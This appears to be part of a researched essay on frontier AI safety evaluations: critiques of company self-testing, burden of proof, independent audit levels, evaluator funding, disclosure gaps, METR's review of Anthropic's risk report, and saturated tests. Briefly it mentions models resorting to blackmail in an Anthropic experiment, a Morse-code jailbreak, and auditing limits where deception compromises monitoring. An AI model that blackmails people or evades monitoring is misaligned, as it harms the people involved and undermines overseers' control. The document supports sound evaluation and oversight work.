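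Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military and safety-critical use, where this criticism is strongest, because a model that scores low on a biological weapons test can still misidentify a target. The criticism is weaker against a test that a company uses only to decide whether a chatbot needs stronger biological safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West also consider many of the catastrophic risks that companies test for speculative, whereas Alfour considers them the main reason to stop. All three agree that testing makes companies look responsible, but Alfour would replace it with something very different from what Khlaaf and Myers West propose.

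When Anthropic weakened its policy in 2026, Khlaaf called it a "strategic announcement" by a company that was open for business. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company was dropping a veneer of safety it had used to market itself, because the veneer no longer served its interests. The change doesn't fit this view neatly, though, because if the old pledge had been pure show, Anthropic could have kept it without giving anything up. The pledge may have started to constrain the company, or looking careful may have become less profitable. These explanations have different implications for whether earlier tests were sincere, and a public announcement isn't enough to determine which is right.

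Honest testing can also reassure people too much. One person who sympathised with Alfour argued that telling a busy politician that today's model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe may leave them less prepared for the model that can. They proposed sharing mainly alarming information. An evaluator who did that would soon lose the trust that makes the information useful, and an employee who did it would be of little help to a company deciding on safeguards. It seems better to say how long the reassuring result is likely to hold.

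### Effort that could go into advocacy

Even a sound, honestly reported test can be a poor use of effort. Alfour (2026) argues in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that people who fear extinction keep finding reasons to do something other than warn the public and politicians. A technically minded person can join an AI company's safety department or an evaluation organisation, a policy specialist can join a think tank that avoids the subject, and a donor can fund any of them. He thinks each choice is defensible on its own, but that together they left the public and politicians uninformed for about ten years.

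Alfour's evidence that the direct approach works comes from Britain, where ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little more than a year and 112 of them supported its campaign. The campaign also led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. Some observers were impressed, including the director of a French organisation that does similar work. One critic, however, counted only about 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters; a different motion on AI had attracted 33 signatures. The critic also found little sign that the supporters he looked up treated AI takeover as a priority. Alfour replied that he was answering experts who had told him politicians would not listen at all. The figures support that limited claim, but they don't show that another pound spent on lobbying would reduce risk more than another pound spent on testing, which his argument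 requires.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, takes a similar view to Alfour. In an exchange quoted in *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*, she wrote that "there is no scientific result that will do the advocacy work for us". In her view, most people know too little about advanced AI for a finding alone to persuade them, so it has to come with a policy and a means of enforcing it. Jim Babcock replied that evaluations also keep experts informed. His point applies well to internal evaluations, since their first audience is the staff who decide on safeguards, and the results can inform those decisions even if no politician reads a system card.

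If companies stopped examining their own models, campaigners would also lose some of their best material. The same critic who counted signatures found one member of Parliament, Ben Lake, giving a speech on superintelligence, much of which was about experiments by Apollo Research. ControlAI tends to cite an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers found that models would resort to blackmail. That experiment tested what models tend to do, not whether they have a dangerous ability, but an AI company ran it.

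The diversion argument is also weaker against internal evaluations because the money belongs to the company. *What's the deal with evals* describes funders as "particularly enchanted with evals", and a charitable foundation could give the same grant to a campaign instead. An AI company that closed its testing team would be unlikely to give the savings to ControlAI. The company does take people from the movement, but the size of that loss depends on what they would otherwise do. A virologist who writes laboratory questions may be hard to replace as a tester and have no particular talent for lobbying. The movement loses more when a company hires a well-known researcher who could have spoken freely to legislators.

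A commenter on *Why I think evals are pretty important and most worth*, a 2026 post, argues that a slowdown and a government that cares about the results should come before careful testing, because such testing needs time and outside evaluators get a few days or weeks before a release. He also argues that some disasters become unavoidable during development or internal use, before the usual tests. Internal testers are better placed than outsiders to deal with that risk because they can examine a model while it is still in training.

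### Who should have to prove what

The arguments so far depend largely on facts, but the burden-of-proof argument also rests on a judgement about who should bear the risk. Alfour says that leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and that they disagree widely about how likely this is and how to prevent it. He argues that anyone who wants to continue developing AI should therefore have to prove that the work will not kill everyone. With evaluations, by contrast, a company may go ahead unless somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous.

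The factual part of the argument is well supported. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) agrees with Grey and Segerie that testers cannot yet show a model to be free of a particular dangerous ability. It cites a system that reliably explained how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the system's release.

An invented example shows how much the burden of proof matters when tests are imperfect. Suppose that one new model in five has a dangerous ability, and that the tests catch 60% of those models and never give a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

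(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%.

When tests find no danger, a rule that allows release unless they find one lets the company release the model. Under a rule that forbids release unless the chance of danger is below 1%, the company holds the same model back. Tests would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models before a clean result could meet that threshold. The evidence is the same under both rules, so when it is inconclusive, the choice of rule determines who loses.

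Internal evaluations put part of the burden on the company, which has to do the testing and pay for it, but they also make the public's position worse. An outsider who thinks a model is dangerous has to make the case without the helpful-only version, the test questions or the full results, against a company that wrote the threshold and decided whether the model had crossed it. However, internal testing doesn't require a company to treat an unclear result as permission to proceed, and companies don't always do so. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it was, and has since argued that developers should have to produce a safety case before continuing frontier training.

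Critics also object to who chooses the acceptable level of risk, and Khlaaf and Myers West make the strongest case. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later helped to found the study of technological risk. Starr held that in a democracy experts should measure risks and society should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Engineers can design to a number like that. In the strictest class of safety system, for example, a protective device may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A threshold such as "meaningful help to a novice" has no such figure, and the company that stands to profit from the model decides what it means.

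Companies could fairly answer that engineers can count valve failures, while nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics to calculate a rate from. The lack of data explains why the thresholds are vague, but it doesn't justify having the companies set them.

Alfour is arguing about what a new law should require, so his argument isn't undermined by the fact that its supporters would have to persuade legislators to pass it. A more serious difficulty is that nobody may be able to supply the proof he wants. Cotra observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that others could verify or falsify. If so, demanding proof now amounts to demanding a halt. Alfour would accept that, but it would be unacceptable to someone who thinks extinction very unlikely,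 or who gives great weight to the medicines and other benefits that a halt would delay. Better tests could narrow the disagreement about the size of the risk, but they could not settle how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it.

Some of Alfour's critics share his aim but think the burden of proof can shift in stages, as it did with medicines. Under a 1906 American law, officials mostly had to show that a drug was adulterated or mislabelled. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and in 1962 it required them to prove that the drug worked and to obtain approval. Each step relied on existing testing methods and institutions, and today's evaluations might play the same part for AI. But Congress acted in 1938 after a poisonous medicine had killed more than a hundred people, and in 1962 after thalidomide had caused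 severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. The gradual route is reasonable if the first AI disasters are small enough to learn from; otherwise, Alfour's case for reversing the burden at once is strongest.

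## The case that it depends on whether outsiders can check

One can believe that companies need to test their own models without taking the results on trust. On this view, an internal evaluation may be a sound basis for the company's own decisions, but it should reassure the public only if someone independent can verify it. Outside checking would mainly reduce false reassurance. It might also improve the tests, because staff who expect outsiders to examine their work have more reason to look hard for danger.

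The companies accept a weaker version of this. According to their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), outside assessments complement internal ones and may help confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts". People who hold the conditional view want outside checks to be routine rather than left to each company's discretion.

### Trust but verify

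In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three scholars for advice on governing AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended the principle of "trust but verify". They studied earlier industries where companies knew more about a danger than outsiders did. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the companies stressed doubt in public. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted the course of global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company called such projections uncertain. The internal research was good in both cases, but the public could not see or check it.

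Bommasani and colleagues argue that a company with private knowledge of a risk and a product to sell has a reason to present the risk selectively, though they do not suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. Publishing more does not fully solve this problem, since tobacco companies kept sowing doubt after outside researchers had published strong evidence. Someone independent also has to confirm that a company's claims match its evidence.

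Bommasani and colleagues see three strengths in independent evaluators: there are thousands of them, they have more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and they have no commercial ties to the developer. By this last standard, a contractor hired by the developer is a "second party", so much of what companies call third-party testing would not qualify. Thousands of people cannot safely be given a helpful-only model, which is one not trained to refuse harmful requests, so for the most dangerous abilities the argument rests mainly on independence. Even for released models, companies' terms of service often forbid safety research. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour that would protect people who test models in good faith from account bans and lawsuits.

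### Levels of assurance

Many of the details that matter are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that auditors examine confidential material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do. Several of its authors work for organisations that could do such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. The paper defines four levels of assurance, and at higher levels the auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them.

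| Level | What auditors do | What an outsider could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months through a remote interface and read some internal documents | The auditors found no glaring danger in that system | The model may have abilities that only sophisticated elicitation brings out; documents may not match practice |
| 2, moderate | Spend months repeating a sample of internal tests, reading decision records and interviewing staff | The company ran those tests as described and followed its release rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas nobody sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
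| 3, high | Follow the company for years with full access to its models | The auditors can see every major training run and release | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Verify continuously, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

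Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year, though they call these estimates very uncertain. In January 2026, they thought the best existing audits reached level 1. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

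At the two lower levels, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A level 2 audit could therefore ease worries that companies are careless, but not worries that they are dishonest.

An accurate audit of one system can also give a misleading picture of the company. Auditors may find that the public chatbot is well controlled but not examine a more capable internal model with wider permissions. Or the company may loosen a filter a week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company and favourable conclusions to lapse when the conditions behind them change.

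### Repeating, reviewing and auditing

An outsider can repeat a company's test, review its reasoning, or audit whether it followed its own policy. An invented example shows what each would catch. A company reports that its new model scored 30% on a virology troubleshooting test. Its policy calls for stronger safeguards at 50%, so the company releases the model with ordinary safeguards. The policy also bars staff from using a model widely until the test is complete.

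Three things have gone wrong. The testers did not give the model a search tool, and with one it would have scored 55%. The company chose the 50% mark without evidence, although expert virologists average only about 22% on the same test. Staff had used the model for three weeks before anyone tested it.

An outsider who repeats the test with better tools will find the higher score. Rerunning it with the company's settings will produce 30% again, which shows that the company reported its result honestly but not that the result is right. A reviewer who reads the company's argument can ask why the mark is more than twice the expert average, even without access to the model. An auditor who compares the usage logs with the policy will find the three weeks of early use, but may not object to the 50% mark, because a company can fully comply with a bad policy.

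Outsiders need different kinds of access to repeat, review or audit an evaluation. Repeating a biology test properly takes a helpful-only model and often the secret questions. Reviewing takes the unredacted report, and auditing takes internal records and interviews. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two of its 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Because METR had read an unredacted version, it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

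Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for level 2 combines repeating with auditing, since the auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. In the invented example, auditors could do both without questioning the 50% mark. Level 2 auditors also verify most or all of the company's safety case, which should expose the problem, but a reader of the one-sentence conclusion could not tell whether they had done this.

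### Choosing and licensing evaluators

Supporters of outside checks disagree about who should give evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues want companies to host embedded evaluators now, who would work there continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or a similar body and, as the practice matures, to a government.

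Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that if evaluators normally work inside companies on the companies' terms, they may end up answering the questions developers want answered. This would be a form of capture, in which overseers come to serve the industry they oversee.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that taking part in a test does not by itself bring authority over its design, resources or publication. In a joint test of AI agents by several governments in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no record shows Kenya running a model. An evaluator embedded in a company, with a desk and a company laptop,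 could also lack authority over the tests.

Charnock and colleagues' terms would give evaluators some of that authority, but the company can decline to renew the arrangement while it is voluntary. Kalkar and colleagues' alternative needs new laws and several institutions that do not exist yet, so for now, rejecting embedded evaluators would mostly leave nobody independent with comparable access. However, temporary terms could become permanent. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the internet, whose early designers built it for a small, trusted community and left security flaws that proved very hard to remove.

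Another proposal is to license evaluators. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets a state agency designate qualified organisations, though it does not require developers to use them. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations that the Department of Commerce licenses.

Brundage and colleagues would prefer a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American financial auditors. Government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also pay more than government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Several governments could appoint members of its board to prevent any one of them from capturing it. Kalkar and colleagues are also open to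 a non-governmental licensing body, if it does no evaluations itself. They would license evaluators only for particular kinds of work, so a licence to assess classroom tutors would not automatically cover cyber abilities.

### Paying them

A licence doesn't stop a company from choosing the most lenient evaluator who holds one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, which failed to reflect the risk. To avoid a repeat, Kalkar and colleagues would make AI companies pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator:

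1. A law requires companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation work their models are likely to need.
2. An administrator collects the money. Neither companies nor evaluators have a role in governing it, and a public body approves its budget.
3. Licensed evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the access they need.
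4. A committee rules out bids that fall short on technical quality, security or expertise, and only then compares prices. The company can object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot pick a replacement.
5. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages, such as collecting the data and submitting the final assessment. The evaluator earns no more for a favourable result, or for finding more faults.
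6. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests and for a second panel when someone disputes a finding. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto this work.

Parts of the scheme have precedents. American drug companies have paid fees towards the official review of their products since 1992, and public companies must pay for the accounting board. A voluntary fund would be easier to set up but would depend on companies' goodwill. Meta, for example, put $130 million into a trust for the board that hears appeals against its content decisions, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

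Brundage and colleagues also worry about companies paying their own auditors, but they think there is too little evidence to recommend a replacement. Besides a pooled fund, they suggest that insurers could pay, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But they say insurance suits the everyday harms of deployed systems better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, so it may be least useful for dangerous capabilities. They also want auditors to avoid relying on one client for much of their income. Financial auditing often uses a limit of 10% or 15% of annual fees, which would be hard to meet with so few frontier developers to audit.

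Even if a company pays for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator, it still controls what the evaluator can access. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator make binding decisions about what the company must hand over. They would also count "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. Evaluators with other work are less exposed to pressure from a company that controls their access. In a comment on *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official ties with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten the organization's survival.

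### Unearned credibility

Weak outside checks can give false reassurance, just as internal tests can. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited the energy company Enron while working for it as a consultant. An AI company could likewise appear to have been properly checked by naming outside testers who had only a few days and little access.

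The usual reply is to publish the limits of each check along with its result. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know how much time and access the testers had, whether the company paid them and whether it restricted what they could say. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state its level of assurance, and Kalkar and colleagues want each finding tied to a particular version and use of a system. This should help regulators and insurers, who have reason to read the details, more than customers who see only the word "audited".

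The stakes are higher if passing a check brings legal benefits. Under a pilot scheme in Connecticut, companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

### Too few evaluators

In early 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Hiring more people from the same circles would add capacity but not much independence, given the personal ties that Alfour complains of.

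Supporters of outside checking think the supply of evaluators can grow. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, calls for public grants and competitions and for governments to build their own evaluation teams. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and pairing large auditing firms with small specialist groups. They would let people who had recently left an AI company do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it. They think such measures could probably extend the lower levels of assurance to most frontier developers.

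Timing is the harder problem. A legal requirement would give people a reason to train as evaluators, but if it takes effect before enough are ready, companies will buy whatever audits they can get. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore phase in requirements as methods improve, and have evaluators say when no reliable method exists for a question. For some dangerous capabilities, the public could then have only the company's word to rely on for years.

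## Do the results support the companies' safety claims?

Outsiders who can't check a dangerous-capability evaluation have to rely mostly on what the company publishes about it. Companies usually argue that a model can't yet do something dangerous because of how it scored on certain tests. Since 2025, several reviewers have examined whether the scores support that conclusion, and they found that companies often left out information readers need to judge this. The inference has also become harder to justify as models have improved. In the case outsiders examined most closely, they agreed with the company's conclusion but thought its argument was inadequate.

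### What companies reported in 2025

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, reviewed the dangerous-capability results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published. He concluded that most of the results did not support the companies' claims.

One of Stein-Perlman's cases was OpenAI's o3, released that April. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which meant that o3 had not reached the High threshold. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 scored so high on one that OpenAI thought the test was nearing its ceiling, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the others. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested a dangerous ability and certainly didn't rule one out. OpenAI did not explain how it concluded from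 the scores that o3 was below the threshold, or what scores would have changed its mind. It could have answered that written tests leave out the laboratory work on which novices get stuck. But if a model can match experts on the tests and still be judged below the threshold, the tests can have contributed little to that judgment.

His Anthropic case concerned Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released together in May 2025. Anthropic gave Opus 4, the stronger model, enhanced safeguards called ASL-3 and left Sonnet 4 with the more basic ASL-2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a trial that bore on this choice. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25%, the Sonnet 4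 group 42% (1.7 times as much) and the Opus 4 group 63% (about 2.5 times).

Anthropic had set the threshold for ASL-3 at 2.8 times the internet group's score, or about 70%. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both scored below it, yet Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The caution was sensible given a margin of error of 13 percentage points, but it means the threshold did not determine which safeguards Opus 4 received. Stein-Perlman called the threshold absurd. He also complained that Anthropic listed thresholds for many tests without saying what most of them meant or which ones it based its decision on. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but this does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because Anthropic had not ruled out that Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards.

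Both cases are now out of date. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology later in 2025, and Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards on most of its later models. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company judged in April 2026 that this model had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons. The companies now argue that their safeguards are good enough, and they seldom argue that their best models can't help a novice. The disputed claims about ability concern higher thresholds, such as designing new weapons or automating AI research.

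### What a reader could check

Stein-Perlman chose his examples to make a point. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) made a more systematic comparison. The three researchers graded the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard they had helped to write for disclosing chemical and biological tests. STREAM has 28 criteria, of which at most 23 apply to any one test. The criteria cover the threat that a test addresses, its construction and scoring, elicitation, the results, the comparison with humans and the interpretation. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the company's account separately. All three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

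OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a test with long written answers. Anthropic did no better than 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind no better than 5 of 19. At least one company fully met 8 of the 23 criteria. The best any company did on another 8 was to meet them partly, and no company met the remaining 7. None gave a sample question, fully described how it elicited the model's capabilities, or said what results would have changed its conclusion.

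These omissions can change what a result appears to show. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of them. OpenAI's use of an easier version of SecureBio's virology test probably hid o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1. OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer and reported that both scored 59%. When SecureBio asked for every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

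STREAM measures disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean the test was bad. The comparison also covers only question-and-answer tests in three reports, all from before the standard existed. But these reports were among the most detailed of their time. Meta, by contrast, said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber dangers, but it did not publish the results. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

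Readers also need to know whether a company tested the model with or without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely reported both. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often it still refused, Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for V3.

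To show why both knowledge and refusals matter, Bowen and colleagues tested four models on chemistry. They estimated what each model knew with about 400 multiple-choice questions, harmless enough that the models almost never refused. They then asked 39 dangerous open-ended questions to see how often each model would answer. GPT-4o and o1 each got 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10% to 15%. GPT-4o and o1 would have looked equally dangerous on a test of knowledge alone, while a test of refusals alone would have put o1 level with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which got only 45% of the chemistry right and so would have been much less useful to someone who got round its refusals. The models are old and 39 questions is a small number, so the figures matter less than the method. SecureBio has tested GPT-6.2 Astra with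 different layers of safeguards switched off in turn, so at least some of this testing now happens.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

These reviewers worked mainly from published material, so they could not tell whether a company had better reasons than it gave. METR was able to check this in 2026, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. The danger there is that a model could take over scientific work and speed it up so much that people lose control of the results. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, or from any weaker model was "very low". It reasoned that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate AI research, the field Anthropic knows best and uses as an early sign for other fields.

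Anthropic gave five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 | What it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs | Solved about 21 of 45 problems on average | The model still failed many hard coding tasks |
| First internal set of research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks | No upper limit on its ability |
| Second internal set of research tasks | 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the skill of an entry-level researcher | The test no longer ruled this out |
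| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought the model met the threshold | Most of the conclusion |
| Rate of improvement across models | Roughly steady, with low confidence | A weak sign that research had not sped up sharply |

Opus 4.6 had nearly reached the top scores on the automated tests, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the staff survey. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Staff doubted it could, saying that it couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

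Anthropic showed METR material that the public did not see, including the survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of research. METR also drew on an earlier review, for which it had read redacted passages and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR nevertheless judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence Anthropic presented was inadequate to establish its conclusion.

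METR's plainest objection was to the answer choices. The most reassuring one available to staff was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would all have chosen it, even though 45% is not very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any figure.

The headline result also came only after Anthropic followed up with five of the 16 respondents, who had first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries, but following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey. If people misread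 a question in both directions and the company corrects only one kind of mistake, the result will look safer than it should. The survey's wording also favored a safer-looking result, since it described the abilities in one table as ones "that we don't expect to see".

METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because software developers had judged this badly in its trials. This objection less clearly counts against Anthropic's safety claim than the others do, because the developers tended to overestimate how much AI was helping them. A similar error at Anthropic would have made the model look more capable than it was.

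Two further objections concerned the argument's logic. Anthropic did not explicitly justify treating AI research as an early sign for other fields, such as weapons research. It also argued only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if a model did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

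METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. This later evidence is a poor substitute for a sound argument before release, because Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model before the public had tried it.

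METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review in April. One covered the original report, and the other took into account two changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would clarify that one person had not directly answered the key question and that survey participants were asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools. METR recommends the version on the original report. The changes make the account of the survey more accurate, but METR's main objections still apply. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

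### Under-elicitation

Even a fully reported test may mislead if the testers failed to bring out what the model could do. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list adequate elicitation among the assumptions behind any argument that a model is safe because it failed a test. They think a company can sometimes justify this assumption for misuse. It can give its testers a helpful-only model, better tools and further training, while the public gets a monitored version. If the testers still fail, a criminal with less access and worse tools will probably fail too. They think testers have no such advantage when a model might cause harm on its own. The testers then have to come close to the limit of the model's ability, and nobody knows how to show that they have.

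Stein-Perlman found signs that elicitation in 2025 was far from that limit. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR had previously measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. That was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

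Results also depend on how many attempts a model is allowed. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Extra attempts alone can produce a jump of this size. A hypothetical model that solves a task on 15% of its attempts will solve it at least once in eight attempts about 73% of the time, if the attempts are independent. The relevant figure depends on the threat. A hacker who can see at once whether an attack has worked can keep trying, but a novice with a flask of cells may lose weeks with each failure and not know which of eight protocols was right.

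Outside testers may also fail to bring out a model's full capabilities, particularly when they have little time. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and ran a small number of tests. It relied mainly on Anthropic's own information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Reviewers who rely on a company's information can catch a bad inference more easily than a badly run test. Companies also still make simple mistakes when running tests. In the same month, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had configured the test wrongly.

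### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. A saturated test can still show that a model has at least a certain ability, but it can't show that the model falls short of a threshold, because that requires an upper limit on its ability. Companies have sometimes kept using such tests. Anthropic described one of its biology tests as saturated in its report on Sonnet 3.7 and stopped treating it as a valid way to rule out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic then stated in its Claude 4 report that the models were below that test's threshold, without mentioning the earlier judgement.

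By 2026 outside evaluators had the same problem. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tried, and METR could not set a limit. But the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The scores alone could not support that conclusion, so METR relied on the model's mistakes, the trend across earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

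Anthropic acknowledged the same difficulty in its August 2026 risk report. Webull reported that Anthropic did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, but was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" in February to "low".

A company can write harder tests, but it takes time to build a task that would occupy a skilled researcher for several weeks, and more time to find out how well people do on it. Meanwhile, the company's safety argument depends more on staff opinion, trends and comparisons between models.

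### How companies now argue that a model is below a threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, treats the model as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons but not with new ones. Much of the argument is a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and still had several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to judge Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports some uncertainty about that judgement.

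The argument is better than the one for Sonnet 4 in 2025, which relied on a comparison with a model that Anthropic couldn't clear. This comparison is with a model that Anthropic had cleared, and it concerns specific weaknesses that are evidence against a dangerous ability. Such comparisons are strongest when the new model is worse in every respect. Anthropic's June card for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, places the model below the threshold for automated research because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test.

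Such an argument still depends on the judgement about the older model. Anthropic had said its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new weapons was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help a well-resourced attacker. If that decision was mistaken, the error could carry over to later models. Small differences also add up. If each of five successive models is 10% better at some task than the one before, the fifth is about 61% better than the model the company started from. Companies that compare each new model with the previous one therefore also need to test against the threshold itself from time to time.

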